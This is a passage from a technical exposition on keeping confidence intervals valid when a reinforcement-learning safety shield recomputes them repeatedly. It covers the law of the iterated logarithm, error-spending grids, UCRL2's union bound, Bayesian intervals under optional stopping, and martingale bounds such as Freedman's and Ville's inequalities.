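The limit superior is the largest value that the ratio comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. After division by n, the law implies that the observed frequency differs from p by almost √( 2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n ) infinitely often, both above and below p. At any one large n, a typical deviation is only about √( p(1 − p)/n ). The extra factor √(2 ln ln n) comes from looking across all n and picking out the largest deviations.

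Fixed-sample intervals have no such factor. Their width shrinks like a constant divided by √n, and the constant depends on δ. Kueffner and colleagues turn this into a lemma about a broad class of intervals. An interval belongs to the class if it always contains the observed frequency and if its largest possible width at count n is, up to constant factors, √( ln(1/δ)/n ). They show that the Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and empirical Bernstein intervals belong to it, the last being an interval whose width depends on the observed variance. For every interval in the class, there is a true probability p such that, for all sufficiently small δ,

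Pr( for every n, C(n) contains p ) = 0.

The proof takes p = 1/2 for convenience, but the same steps work for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If C(n) contains both the observed frequency and p, the distance between them is at most the interval's width, which for large n is at most K√( ln(1/δ)/n ) for some constant K. If every interval contained p, the distance would stay within this bound for all large n. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the distance exceeds the bound infinitely often with probability 1.

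Many programs keep the intersection of all intervals so far, so that the reported interval never widens. With fixed-sample intervals at a constant δ, this makes the problem worse, because a single miss permanently removes the true value from the intersection, and by the lemma a miss will eventually occur.

It may take a very long time, though. For a Hoeffding interval around p = 1/2, the deviation in the law reaches the half-width when ln ln n = ln(2/δ), or n = e^(2/δ). That is about 2 × 10¹⁷ trials for δ = 0.05 and about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for δ = 0.01. The law implies that no fixed-sample interval of this kind can be valid at all counts at once, but the finite tables are a better guide to the size of the error within a robot's lifetime.

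Kueffner and colleagues also prove that the stronger requirement is necessary. A sequence of intervals is right with probability at least 1 − δ at every stopping time if and only if it is right at all counts simultaneously with that probability. Simultaneous validity implies validity at every stopping time, because an error at the stopping time is an error at some count. The converse follows from the rule "stop at the first error, or at count n if there has been none". Validity at this stopping time means that an error occurs by count n with probability at most δ. This holds for every n, so the probability of any error is at most δ. An observer who doesn't know p couldn't carry out the rule, but it is a legitimate stopping time for each fixed p.

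### Stopping at a chosen width

Some stopping rules do no harm. Suppose an engineer samples a single state-action pair until the Hoeffding half-width has fallen to ε. The half-width depends only on n, so the rule stops at the first n with

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

She could have calculated the number of attempts before collecting any data. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is 1,060 regardless of their outcomes, so the rule uses a fixed sample size even though it looks sequential.

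A stopping rule based on width can easily come to depend on the data. Software often cuts intervals off at 0 and 1, the limits of a probability, and the width that remains depends on the data. If the ledge interval is cut off at 0, its width equals its upper end, so "stop when the width is below 0.10" becomes "stop when the upper end is below 0.10". The engineer has to apply her rule to the width before the cut.

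With several pairs, she also has to wait until all of them have reached the required count. By then some will have extra visits, and the number of extra visits may depend on outcomes. She can restore the guarantee by calculating each interval from only the first 1,060 visits to its pair, much as Strehl and Littman's agent ignores visits beyond the mth.

The width of a Clopper-Pearson interval depends on the number of slips as well as on n. After 1,024 attempts at δ = 0.01, the interval is about 0.036 wide with 50 slips and about 0.08 wide with 512. When slips are fairly rare, a record that happens to contain too few of them gives a narrow interval, and sampling stops early. If the record contains too many, the interval is wider and sampling continues, which tends to correct the error. The errors that remain therefore disproportionately make the action look safer than it is.

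Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion*, find this mistake in work by Franzén, who took the fixed-sample interval as soon as it was narrow enough and assumed that it kept its confidence level. Frey (2010) examined the procedure in detail in *Fixed-Width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Proportion*. According to Kueffner and colleagues, Frey weights the probability of an error at each stopping count by the probability of stopping there, and shows that sequential Clopper-Pearson intervals fall short of their nominal coverage for some parameters.

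*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes Frey's remedy, which is to calculate in advance a smaller error probability δ* such that intervals at level δ*, recomputed after every sample, have an overall error of at most δ. Finding δ* becomes very hard even for sample sizes between about 100 and 1,000. Each δ* is also specific to one stopping rule, whereas when a shield unblocks an action depends on many pairs and on a threshold.

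Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of statistical model checkers, programs that estimate the behaviour of a probabilistic system from simulated runs. Of the ten that can sample until a probability estimate reaches a target precision, only two used a method with a proven guarantee, in both cases the Hoeffding bound. Several others recompute an approximate normal interval until it is narrow enough. Chow and Robbins had shown that the coverage of this procedure approaches the nominal level as the target width goes to zero, but their result does not guarantee the coverage at any particular width.

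A safe alternative is to fix the sample size in advance for the worst case. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, Budde and colleagues give 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson, whose interval is widest when the observed frequency is 1/2. Another is to use part of δ for a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to fix the size of a second sample. Both methods suit an experimenter with a simulator better than a shield that must decide during operation whether an action is safe yet.

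### A two-step counterexample

Even Hoeffding intervals fail under a width rule once the model has more than one uncertain step. Kueffner and colleagues construct an example in which the returned interval is wrong with probability 1. They mix up the indices of the two actions in their appendix, but the construction works as follows.

In the start state, the only action is a, which leads to a middle state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. In the middle state, the only action is b, which always leads to the goal. The probability of reaching the goal is therefore p. An algorithm that doesn't know these probabilities keeps a confidence interval for each action, with error probability δ/2. It multiplies the two lower ends to get a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, and the two upper ends to get an upper bound.

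Suppose the algorithm samples a repeatedly and restarts whenever it reaches the middle state, so it never tries b. The interval for b stays at [0, 1]. If the interval for a after n samples is [L(n), U(n)], the product is [0, U(n)], with width U(n). The algorithm stops when the width is below a target precision ε, which happens to equal p, so it stops exactly when U(n) < p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens with probability 1, and the interval [0, U(n)] then excludes the true answer. The actual coverage is therefore 0 instead of the nominal 1 − δ.

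The example as printed has b sampled without end, which can't work because b succeeds with probability 1, and the upper end of an interval containing the observed frequency of 1 never falls below 1. An algorithm that knows which successors are possible would also get around the example, by seeing that b has only one and concluding that its probability is 1. To prevent this, Kueffner and colleagues suggest giving b a tiny probability β of failure. The true answer is then p(1 − β), slightly below p, and the upper end at the moment of stopping could land between the two. The probability of this goes to 0 as β does, so the algorithm can still be made to fail almost every time.

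The example is contrived, since the target precision equals the unknown probability and the sampling strategy neglects b. But nearly the same situation arises naturally with a shield, which bases its decision on comparing only the upper end of the interval with a fixed threshold.

If an action's slip probability p is exactly θ, the upper end of a fixed-sample interval will fall below θ at some count with probability 1. This is harmless when p = θ, because a risk of θ is acceptable. But the probability that it happens within the first M attempts is a polynomial in p, and therefore continuous. If M is large enough, this probability is close to 1 at p = θ, and so also at some values of p slightly above θ. Therefore, for any probability below 1, there is an action with slip probability above θ that a shield will unblock with at least that probability if it recomputes the interval after every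 attempt.

Such an action exceeds the threshold only slightly, and the intervals are narrow when errors occur after very many attempts. The figures for slip probabilities of 0.12 and 0.15 suggest that if the shield ever permits a clearly unsafe action, it first does so early. This limits the damage from a single wrong permission, but it doesn't restore the safety theorem, which needs correct intervals.

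### The dispute over published proofs

Kueffner and colleagues say that six papers on learning Markov decision processes make this mistake in their correctness proofs. The methods in these papers sample the environment, compute intervals, solve the resulting interval MDP, and repeat until the answer is precise enough, using the full δ in every round. Kueffner and colleagues say the proofs rely on each round being correct with probability 1 − δ and assume that stopping doesn't change this. Two of these critics, Weininger and Wienhöft, each co-authored a different one of the six papers.

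They credit *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* with avoiding the error by dividing δ over the rounds, but report that a bug in the original program kept it from dividing δ properly.

The logical part of the criticism is convincing. A proof that uses only the fixed-sample validity of each interval would apply equally to Clopper-Pearson intervals, and Frey's analysis shows that the conclusion can be false for those. The published programs may still give correct answers. Kueffner and colleagues concede that they found no case in which an implementation with Hoeffding's bound fails reliably, which they attribute to the bound being conservative.

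The size of this reserve depends on p. At δ = 0.01, a Hoeffding interval for a fair coin misses at a fixed large count with a probability of only about 0.0011. For repeated checks, Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, gives an approximation. If a program recomputes the interval after every toss from the 1,000th to the millionth, the probability of at least one miss is about 4 percent, four times the nominal error. For a ledge with a slip probability just above 0.10, the probability that the upper end is ever too low over the same range is at most a few in a million. This probability is so small because Hoeffding's bound allows for the variance of a fair coin, and a rare event varies much less.

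An engineer who switches to Clopper-Pearson intervals to save samples loses this protection. At the same ledge and over the same range of counts, the probability that the upper end is too low at some count rises to roughly 11 percent, against a nominal 0.5 percent for that side. The concession is therefore reassuring about older programs that use Hoeffding's bound for rare accidents, but much less so about more efficient programs that keep the old proof. Even the 4 percent for the fair coin is the chance that the interval is wrong at one or more counts in the range. A program that isn't designed to stop at those counts will usually stop where the interval is right, so the failure may not show up in its results.

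One of the six papers is *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by Suilen, Simão, Parker and Jansen. Its method updates probability intervals as data arrive and, according to the abstract, "may be stopped at any time" to compute a robust policy. The intervals come from a Bayesian scheme, which raises the question of whether stopping rules matter for them.

### What a Bayesian interval guarantees

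A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for the unknown probability p and updates it to a posterior distribution in the light of the data. Suppose the record consists of n attempts with k slips, in a particular order, and the rule says to stop there. The probability of obtaining this record and stopping is

p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) × 1,

where the final factor is 1 because the record alone determines whether to stop. It doesn't involve p, so it has no influence on the posterior. After 50 slips in 1,024 crossings, the posterior is the same whether an engineer fixed the number of crossings in advance or the shield stopped because the result looked good.

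A credible interval has posterior probability 1 − δ, and its guarantee holds under any stopping rule that ends the sampling. If p is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from p, the interval at the moment of stopping contains p with probability 1 − δ given any record, and therefore also on average over all records. At the ledge, no fixed-sample interval could give this guarantee conditional on having stopped.

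The two kinds of guarantee differ sharply in that example. A Bayesian shield with a uniform prior would unblock crossing once the posterior probability of a slip rate above 0.10 is at most 0.05. That happens after 28 attempts with no slips, 45 with one slip, 60 with two, 75 with three and 88 with four. This rule is almost the same as the one with Clopper-Pearson intervals, and unblocks exactly one attempt sooner in each case.

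If slip probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across many ledges, at most 5 percent of the ledges it unblocks are too dangerous, no matter how often it checks. But for a single ledge with a slip probability just above 0.10, it wrongly unblocks crossing within 88 attempts with probability 0.124. In a mountain range where every ledge has a slip probability of 0.11, every ledge it unblocks is too dangerous.

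The law of the iterated logarithm doesn't contradict the Bayesian guarantee, which is an average over the prior. If p is slightly above 0.10, a rule that stops when the upper end falls below 0.10 gives a wrong interval whenever it stops. But a uniform prior gives little weight to values that close to the threshold, and the failures there are averaged with successes at other values of p. Making the interval fail for every p would require the rule "stop when the interval excludes p", which a Bayesian who knows only the data can't follow.

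Some statisticians regard this as a reason to abandon error rates. In a review of the book *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that a testing procedure's error rates are the wrong tool for interpreting data, and that we should instead use the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity. That is a serious position for a scientist asking what one experiment has shown. But the designer of a shield needs error rates, because she has to say how often a mechanism will make a dangerous mistake in an environment she doesn't know.

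The Bayesian answer to her question depends on a good prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) respond to Rouder, a psychologist who had argued that stopping rules pose no problem for Bayesian tests. By varying his simulation experiment, they show that resistance to optional stopping can break down when researchers use default priors, which are chosen for convenience rather than from knowledge of the subject. They distinguish four types of default priors, with consequences that range from none to quite severe. They study hypothesis tests based on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, but credible intervals depend on the prior in the same way.

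Designers usually choose a shield's prior for convenience. Uniform and Dirichlet priors make the updates easy to compute, but few designers would claim that the slip probabilities of the ledges in their environment follow such a distribution. If earlier deployments have provided good evidence about how slip probabilities vary, a Bayesian shield can offer a meaningful guarantee about its average performance over similar environments. A guarantee for each environment separately, whatever its transition probabilities, requires intervals that remain valid at every count.

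## Dividing the error probability over sample counts

After dividing δ among thousands of transitions, a designer can divide each transition's share again among the sample counts at which the shield will compute its interval. This is the simplest way to keep the error bound valid when the shield recomputes intervals. It requires only the union bound and a schedule fixed before the agent's first step.

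### The schedule and its proof

Let δ be the error probability for a single transition. The designer chooses an increasing list of sample counts n₁, n₂, …, called a grid, and error shares δ₁, δ₂, … whose sum is at most δ. When the agent has visited the pair n_i times, the shield computes a fixed-sample interval from those outcomes with error probability δ_i. It keeps this interval until the count reaches the next grid point. Before the first grid point, it uses the range from 0 to 1.

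Let E_i be the event that the interval computed from the first n_i entries on the pair's tape misses the true probability p. The designer chose n_i in advance, so the fixed-sample guarantee applies and Pr(E_i) ≤ δ_i. By the union bound,

Pr( at least one E_i occurs ) ≤ Σ δ_i ≤ δ.

This is the first theorem of Kueffner and colleagues, and it holds for every kind of fixed-sample interval.

The visit count can be random because the events E_i depend only on the tape, not on the agent. Suppose the shield consults its interval after N visits, where N may depend in any way on earlier outcomes. It uses the interval for the largest grid point that is at most N. If that interval is wrong, the corresponding E_i has occurred. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of these events occurs, so the guarantee also holds at every stopping time, including when the shield unblocks an action.

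The proof requires the interval at n_i to use exactly the first n_i outcomes. If the grid consists of powers of two and the shield updates after 1,500 visits, it has to ignore the last 476 outcomes.

The agent can intersect all the intervals it has computed so far for a state-action pair, because if every interval contains the true value, so does their intersection. If the intersection is ever empty, at least one interval was wrong. This may be due to chance, which has probability at most δ, or the pair's transition probabilities may not be fixed, for example because the weather at the ledge has changed.

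### What the repair costs at the ledge

With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width at grid point n_i is

√( ( ln(2/δ) + ln(δ/δ_i) ) / (2n_i) ).

The second logarithm is the price of the repair. Two rules for choosing the shares are common. Under quadratic spending, δ_i = 6δ/(π²i²), which adds up to δ because the sum of 1/i² is π²/6. Under exponential spending, δ_i = δ/2^i. (The general formula in Kueffner and colleagues' paper has the normalising constant upside down, which would make the quadratic shares add up to about 2.7δ. The description of their program gives the correct 6/π².)

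The table applies both rules to the ledge, with 50 slips in 1,024 attempts and δ = 0.01. The powers-of-two grid starts at 2, so 1,024 is its tenth point. The last column assumes that the slip frequency stays at 0.0488.

| Schedule | Error share at 1,024 | Half-width | Upper end | Attempts needed to allow crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, fixed in advance | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.0997 | 1,024 |
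| Quadratic, powers of two | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.071 | 0.120 | 2,048 |
| Exponential, powers of two | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.077 | 0.126 | 4,096 |
| Quadratic, every count | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.098 | 0.147 | about 4,300 |
| Exponential, every count | 6 × 10⁻³¹¹ | 0.591 | 0.640 | never |

The record that barely met the requirement for a single planned look fails under every repaired schedule, so the shield blocks crossing. With quadratic spending on powers of two, the shield would have allowed crossing after 1,024 attempts with at most 29 slips. With quadratic spending at every count, the limit would have been two slips.

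A designer who knows that the robot will make at most 1,024 attempts can also give every count the same share, δ/1,024, much as Strehl and Littman divide by their maximum number of visits, m. The half-width at 1,024 attempts is then 0.077. Exponential spending on powers of two gives the same half-width there, because its share at any grid point n is δ/n.

The repair widens intervals by a smaller percentage in a large model, where δ is already tiny. In the gridworld with 253,125 conceivable transitions and an overall error probability of 0.05, quadratic spending on powers of two makes the interval after 1,024 visits 15 percent wider than it would be with a single look. At the ledge the increase is 40 percent. The repair adds the same amount under the square root in both cases, but the logarithm already there is three times as large in the gridworld.

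### Fine and coarse grids

Kueffner and colleagues work out how fast the intervals shrink under each combination. Up to constant factors, and for a fixed δ, quadratic spending at every count gives a width of √(ln n / n). Quadratic spending on powers of two gives √(ln ln n / n), because the index i is only log₂ n. This is the best possible rate, since by the law of the iterated logarithm the observed frequency deviates from the true probability by that much infinitely often. Exponential spending on powers of two gives √(ln n / n) again.

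They also prove that on any grid, polynomial spending eventually gives narrower intervals than exponential spending. For the two rules in the table, the exponential shares are larger only from the second to the fifth grid point, so on a grid of powers of two the quadratic rule gives narrower intervals from 64 visits onwards.

With a coarse grid, the shield uses old data between grid points. Even so, the powers-of-two interval at the ledge is slightly narrower than the gap-free grid's just before the next power of two. After 2,047 attempts, it still has the half-width of 0.071 that it had at 1,024, while quadratic spending at every count gives 0.072 with twice as much data. Using shares that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/i^1.1, reduces the gap-free grid's half-width at 1,024 attempts from 0.098 to 0.086.

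One grid between these extremes adds a point between each pair of neighbouring powers of two. This makes 1,024 the nineteenth point and raises the half-width there from 0.071 to 0.076, but it also lets the shield update at 1,448 attempts, where the half-width is 0.064. At 2,048 attempts the half-width is 0.054 instead of 0.051, which is too wide to allow crossing at the old slip frequency, so the robot has to wait until 2,896. Stitching avoids most of this compromise by combining a coarse grid with a martingale bound between its points.

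It often helps more to start the grid later. Even with the full δ, the Hoeffding half-width is 0.102 after 256 attempts and larger after fewer, so the upper end cannot fall below 0.10 at any of these counts. Yet under quadratic spending, the grid points from 2 to 256 use 93 percent of δ. If the grid starts at 512, then 1,024 is its second point and the half-width there is 0.059 instead of 0.071. The designer can validly choose the starting point this way because the calculation uses only θ and δ, which she knows before the first attempt. In a larger model she may still want some early intervals, since an action can depend on several uncertain probabilities and a rough bound on one of them may be enough.

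The gaps between grid points matter more when the shield controls how much data the robot collects. Suppose the shield blocks crossing after 1,024 attempts, and the robot bypasses it on one visit in a hundred. Reaching the next grid point at 2,048 then takes about 102,000 visits to the ledge. Similarly, a permission granted at 2,048 lasts until 4,096, even if the robot starts to slip often. The designer can shorten this second delay without using any of δ by letting the shield withdraw permission between grid points on any evidence she chooses. As long as a safe action remains, blocking too much reduces reward but not safety, so only permissions need the coverage guarantee.

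### Why exponential spending fails on an evenly spaced grid

In the last row of the table, the half-width hardly changes however long the robot tries. With δ_n = δ/2ⁿ at every count n, it is

√( ( ln(2/δ) + n ln 2 ) / (2n) ),

which approaches √( (ln 2)/2 ) ≈ 0.589 as n grows. The price of the repair increases in proportion to n, and so does the amount of data, so the two cancel.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson intervals doesn't fix this. Suppose the robot never slips. If the slip probability were 1/2, a record of n attempts without a slip would have probability 1/2ⁿ, which halves with each further attempt. The error share also halves with each attempt, and so does the threshold that the record's probability must fall below to rule out a slip probability of 1/2. The record's probability therefore never falls below the threshold, and the upper end of the interval stays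 above 0.5 however many attempts the robot makes.

Kueffner and colleagues prove more generally that the largest possible width doesn't converge to 0 for any interval in their class of fixed-sample intervals, with any evenly spaced grid and any exponential spending rule. Wider spacing makes the limiting width smaller, but not 0. If the shield recomputes after every b attempts and halves the share each time, the Hoeffding half-width approaches √( (ln 2)/(2b) ). With b = 100 this is 0.059, still too wide for the shield to allow crossing the ledge at a slip frequency of 0.0488. With b = 1,000 it is 0.019, and the shield would eventually allow crossing.

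If the grid points are the square numbers, exponential spending gives intervals that shrink to zero, but only at the rate n^(−1/4), so halving the width takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much.

### UCRL2: a union over all possible counts

Reinforcement learning theorists used this kind of union bound well before anyone applied it to shields. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, an algorithm that learns to collect reward in an unknown Markov decision process. It keeps a set of plausible models and follows a policy that would be nearly optimal in the most rewarding of them. A shield plans for the worst plausible model instead, but both need the true model to be in the set.

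Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and t the current time step. For rewards between 0 and 1, as *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restates the method, UCRL2 takes the average observed reward of a pair plus or minus

√( 3.5 ln(2SAt/δ) / N(s,a) ).

The formula contains the random count N(s,a), and the factor in front of the logarithm makes this legitimate. For a fixed count n, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error probability to 2(δ/(2SAt))⁷, because n cancels. At time t, the count of a pair can only be one of the numbers below t, and there are SA pairs. Adding up all the combinations gives at most

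SAt × 2(δ/(2SAt))⁷ = δ(δ/(2SAt))⁶.

The sum of this over all t is far smaller than δ, so the reward intervals are valid at all times and counts simultaneously.

For the transitions, UCRL2 limits the sum of the absolute errors in a pair's successor probabilities to √( 14S ln(2At/δ) / N(s,a) ). The reasoning is the same. This sum is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of successors, so one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2^S groups and add up the failure probabilities. N(s,a) cancels again, so the resulting bound on the failure probability does not depend on it.

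These bounds are loose. If the ledge were the only pair, every step were a crossing and a slip counted as a reward of 1, the half-width after 1,024 attempts at δ = 0.01 would be about 0.20. One reason is that the union bound runs over both time steps and counts, so UCRL2 assigns more error probability to an old interval at every new step. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) removes this duplication. Its proof uses the tape argument, treating the nth visit to a pair as reading the nth element of an independent sequence, and indexes each interval only by its count. A single failure event with probability at most δ/3 then covers every recomputation in an endless run.

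UCRL2 also limits how often it recomputes its policy. It divides the run into internal episodes and, as *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) describes the rule, ends an episode once some pair has received at least as many visits during the episode as in all the time before it. At that point the pair's count has at least doubled. A pair with n visits can therefore end at most about log₂ n + 1 episodes, which is the core of a short proof in *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks* (2019) for a similar algorithm. For UCRL2 itself, *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) cites a limit of

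1 + 2SA + SA log₂(T/(SA))

episodes in T steps. In the gridworld with 225 states and 5 actions, this allows at most about 13,300 recomputations in a million steps.

UCRL2 needs a union over all counts because the doubling rule doesn't restrict its intervals to counts that are powers of two. An episode ends when any one pair doubles its count, and the other pairs can then have any number of visits. If another pair ends an episode when the robot has crossed the ledge 700 times, UCRL2 computes the ledge interval from 700 outcomes. A shield can still use the doubling rule to decide when to recompute and get the narrower intervals of the powers-of-two grid, but for the ledge it must then use the interval from the first 512 crossings.

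### Halving the error probability at each inference

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, divides δ over rounds of computation instead of over visits. Its algorithm estimates the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, using the same cycle of sampling, computing intervals and solving the model as the six papers that Kueffner and colleagues criticise. It chooses actions at random in the first round and later prefers those that look best under the current bounds. Each round uses all the data so far and solves the model from scratch.

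The algorithm allots round i an error probability of δ/2^i, so the total over all rounds is at most δ. Within a round, it divides δ/2^i equally over the transitions. It may not know how many transitions there are, but if each has probability at least p_min, a state-action pair has at most 1/p_min successors. Each transition therefore receives δ/2^i times p_min, divided by the number of state-action pairs found so far.

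In a small example from the paper, there are six pairs, p_min is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the algorithm allows for twelve transitions. For a pair with 500 visits, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.074 in the first round. If the pair still has only 500 visits in the tenth round, the margin is 0.108, because the algorithm has computed the interval nine more times and each computation uses part of δ.

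The rounds also have to grow longer. In their experiments, Ashok and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs in every round, which amounts to exponential spending on an evenly spaced grid. The margin for a pair visited b times per round then approaches √( (ln 2)/(2b) ). This limit is 0.006 if every run visits the pair once, but 0.059 if only one run in a hundred does. The paper's convergence theorem states that for any desired precision, some choice of round length achieves it. A constant length must be large enough for the desired precision, and no constant is large enough for every precision. Kueffner and colleagues double the number of runs from round to round in their reimplementation, which removes this lower limit on the margin.

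Halving δ allows a union bound over the repeated inferences but doesn't account for the random counts within each one. According to the correctness proof, every round depends on a fixed set of simulations and hence on "fixed values of the counters". But only the number of runs is fixed, so the visit counts are random, as in data sets with a fixed number of episodes. From the second round on, the counts also depend on actions chosen in response to earlier outcomes. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the stated confidence, even if Hoeffding's bound is conservative enough that the error doesn't show in practice.

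Because of the bug in the original program, the 2019 precision figures may not hold at the confidence level the theorem guarantees. Kueffner and colleagues fixed the bug before using the method as a baseline.

Kueffner and colleagues reverse the order, dividing δ first over the state-action pairs and then, within each pair, over its visit counts. A pair without new visits keeps its old interval and uses no more of δ, however often the program solves the model. The intervals also remain valid when the visit counts are random, because each share of δ now belongs to a fixed position on a tape.

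## Martingale bounds that hold at every sample count

Using a grid means counting the interval at each grid point as a separate chance of error, even though neighbouring intervals share most of their data. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on experiments that adapt while they run, objects that error-spending schedules in general do not use the data's martingale structure. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything recorded so far, equals its current value. Bounds on such a process can hold at all sample counts at once, so the shield can update an interval after every visit and use every outcome.

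### A martingale on the environment's clock

Take one transition, from the pair (s,a) to the successor s′, with true probability p. Number the environment's steps 1, 2, 3, … wherever the agent happens to be. Let V_i be 1 if the agent takes action a in state s at step i, and 0 otherwise. Let Y_i be 1 if step i leads to s′, and 0 otherwise. Now define

M_t = Σ V_i (Y_i − p), summed over the steps i = 1, …, t.

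If the slip probability at the ledge is 0.05, each slip raises M by 0.95, each safe crossing lowers it by 0.05, and steps elsewhere leave it unchanged. After t steps with N_t visits to the ledge, M_t equals N_t(p̂ − p), so dividing a bound on M_t by N_t gives a confidence interval for p.

M is a martingale because each step t adds 0 on average, given the record just before its outcome. This growing record, called a filtration, contains all earlier states, actions, random choices and shields, plus the action the agent has just chosen. The record determines V_t. If V_t is 0, the step adds 0. If V_t is 1, the expected value of Y_t given the record is p by the Markov property, so the step adds 0 on average.

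This argument requires only that the policy not depend on future outcomes. The agent may be learning, exploratory steps may bypass the shield, and the shield may have changed one step earlier because of the same data. But the choice of V_t must not depend on Y_t. For example, if an engineer deletes some crossings from the log after seeing how they ended, M is no longer a martingale.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same technique to find the best of several options. Its algorithm uses everything seen so far to pick the next option and to decide whether a human should audit an automatic score. For each option, the outcome minus its mean, multiplied by the indicator that the algorithm chose that option, again has expectation zero at every step.

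The construction also works with hidden weather, where the tape argument fails, if we replace p at each step with the slip probability given the record and the current weather. The interval then covers the average slip probability over the crossings the robot has made, which may be far from the probability at the next crossing.

### Azuma-Hoeffding and Freedman

The steps of M lie between −p and 1 − p, a range of width 1. For such a martingale, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives, for each fixed number of steps T,

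Pr( |M_T| ≥ x ) ≤ 2 exp(−2x²/T).

This is Hoeffding's bound without the independence assumption. Hoeffding pointed out the extension to martingales in 1963, and Azuma developed it in 1967, as Howard, Ramdas and colleagues recount in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018).

The inequality holds however the agent's choices depend on the past, but T must be fixed in advance and counts every step of the environment, including those far from the ledge. If the robot crosses the ledge on one step in ten, 1,024 crossings take 10,240 steps. At δ = 0.01 the bound on |M| is then 165, and dividing by 1,024 gives a half-width of 0.161. One can't replace T with the visit count, because that count is random. Counting time in crossings from the start restores the half-width of 0.051, but only for a number of crossings fixed beforehand. Azuma-Hoeffding therefore gives no guarantee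 for an interval that the shield selects because it looks favourable.

Bounds for Markov chains are also often stated in terms of the total number of environment steps. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) uses a bound by Wolfer and Kontorovich, which limits the error in a chain's estimated transition probabilities after t steps, for each t separately. The bound depends on the long-run share of time the chain spends in its least visited state and on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If an agent with a fixed policy spent equal time in all 225 states of the gridworld, the bound's leading term would require about 4.7 billion steps to guarantee, at 95 percent confidence, that the absolute errors at each state add up to at most 0.05. An agent whose shield and policy keep changing has no fixed long-run shares, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

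Hoeffding also considered a version that covers every count up to a fixed maximum. If the designer limits the robot to 1,024 crossings, then with probability at least 0.99, |M| stays below 52.1 at every count up to that limit. The half-width after n crossings is 52.1/n, which is 0.102 after 512 crossings and 0.051 after 1,024. The width at 1,024 is the same as for a single look planned at that count. The shield may stop at any point before the maximum, but it has no valid interval after the maximum.

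Freedman's inequality (1975) takes account of how little a rare event varies. Let W_t be the accumulated variance of the steps, each calculated given the record before it. If no step exceeds 1 in absolute value, then

Pr( at some t, W_t ≤ m and M_t ≥ x ) ≤ ( m/(x + m) )^(x + m) · e^x.

Each crossing adds p(1 − p) to the accumulated variance W, where p is the slip probability, whereas Hoeffding's bound in effect uses the maximum of 1/4. W depends on the unknown p, but the designer can test each candidate value of p separately. If the number of crossings is fixed in advance at 1,024, 50 slips then rule out slip probabilities above about 0.078, compared with 0.0997 for Hoeffding's bound. Freedman's inequality covers all times at which W is at most m, but the designer still has to choose m beforehand.

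### Ville's inequality

The fixed horizon disappears with an inequality that Jean Ville published in his 1939 thesis on gambling and randomness. It concerns supermartingales, whose expected next value is at most the current value. Let L be a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at 1. Then

Pr( L_t ≥ 1/δ for some t ) ≤ δ.

One can think of L as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro, never borrows and never gets a bet in her favour. The probability that her wealth ever reaches 100 euros is at most 1 percent, however long she plays.

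*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives the short proof. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as her wealth reaches 1/δ. The record before each round determines whether she has already stopped. Her wealth doesn't rise on average while she is playing and stays the same after she stops, so her expected wealth after any fixed number m of rounds is at most 1. If she has stopped by then, her wealth is at least 1/δ, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most δ. This bound holds for every m, so letting m grow shows that the probability she ever reaches 1/δ is also at most δ.

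Ville's inequality extends Markov's bound on the wealth at one fixed time to the highest wealth ever reached, without loosening it. Many authors attribute the result to Doob, but Howard and colleagues note that Doob repeatedly credited Ville.

### From a straight line to a Gaussian average

To apply the inequality to M, one needs a nonnegative supermartingale that becomes large whenever M does. For a variable Y between 0 and 1 with mean p, Hoeffding's lemma states that

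E[ exp(λ(Y − p)) ] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every real λ.

The logarithm of the left-hand side is 0 at λ = 0 and has slope 0 there. Its second derivative is the variance of a variable confined to the interval from 0 to 1, which can't exceed 1/4. Integrating twice gives λ²/8. It follows that

L_t(λ) = exp( λM_t − λ²N_t/8 )

is a supermartingale starting at 1. A step elsewhere multiplies it by 1, and a visit to the pair multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. N_t can be random here because the record already shows whether step t is a visit before its outcome is known.

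Applying Ville's inequality to λ and −λ, with error probability δ/2 each, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the half-width

ln(2/δ)/(λn) + λ/8

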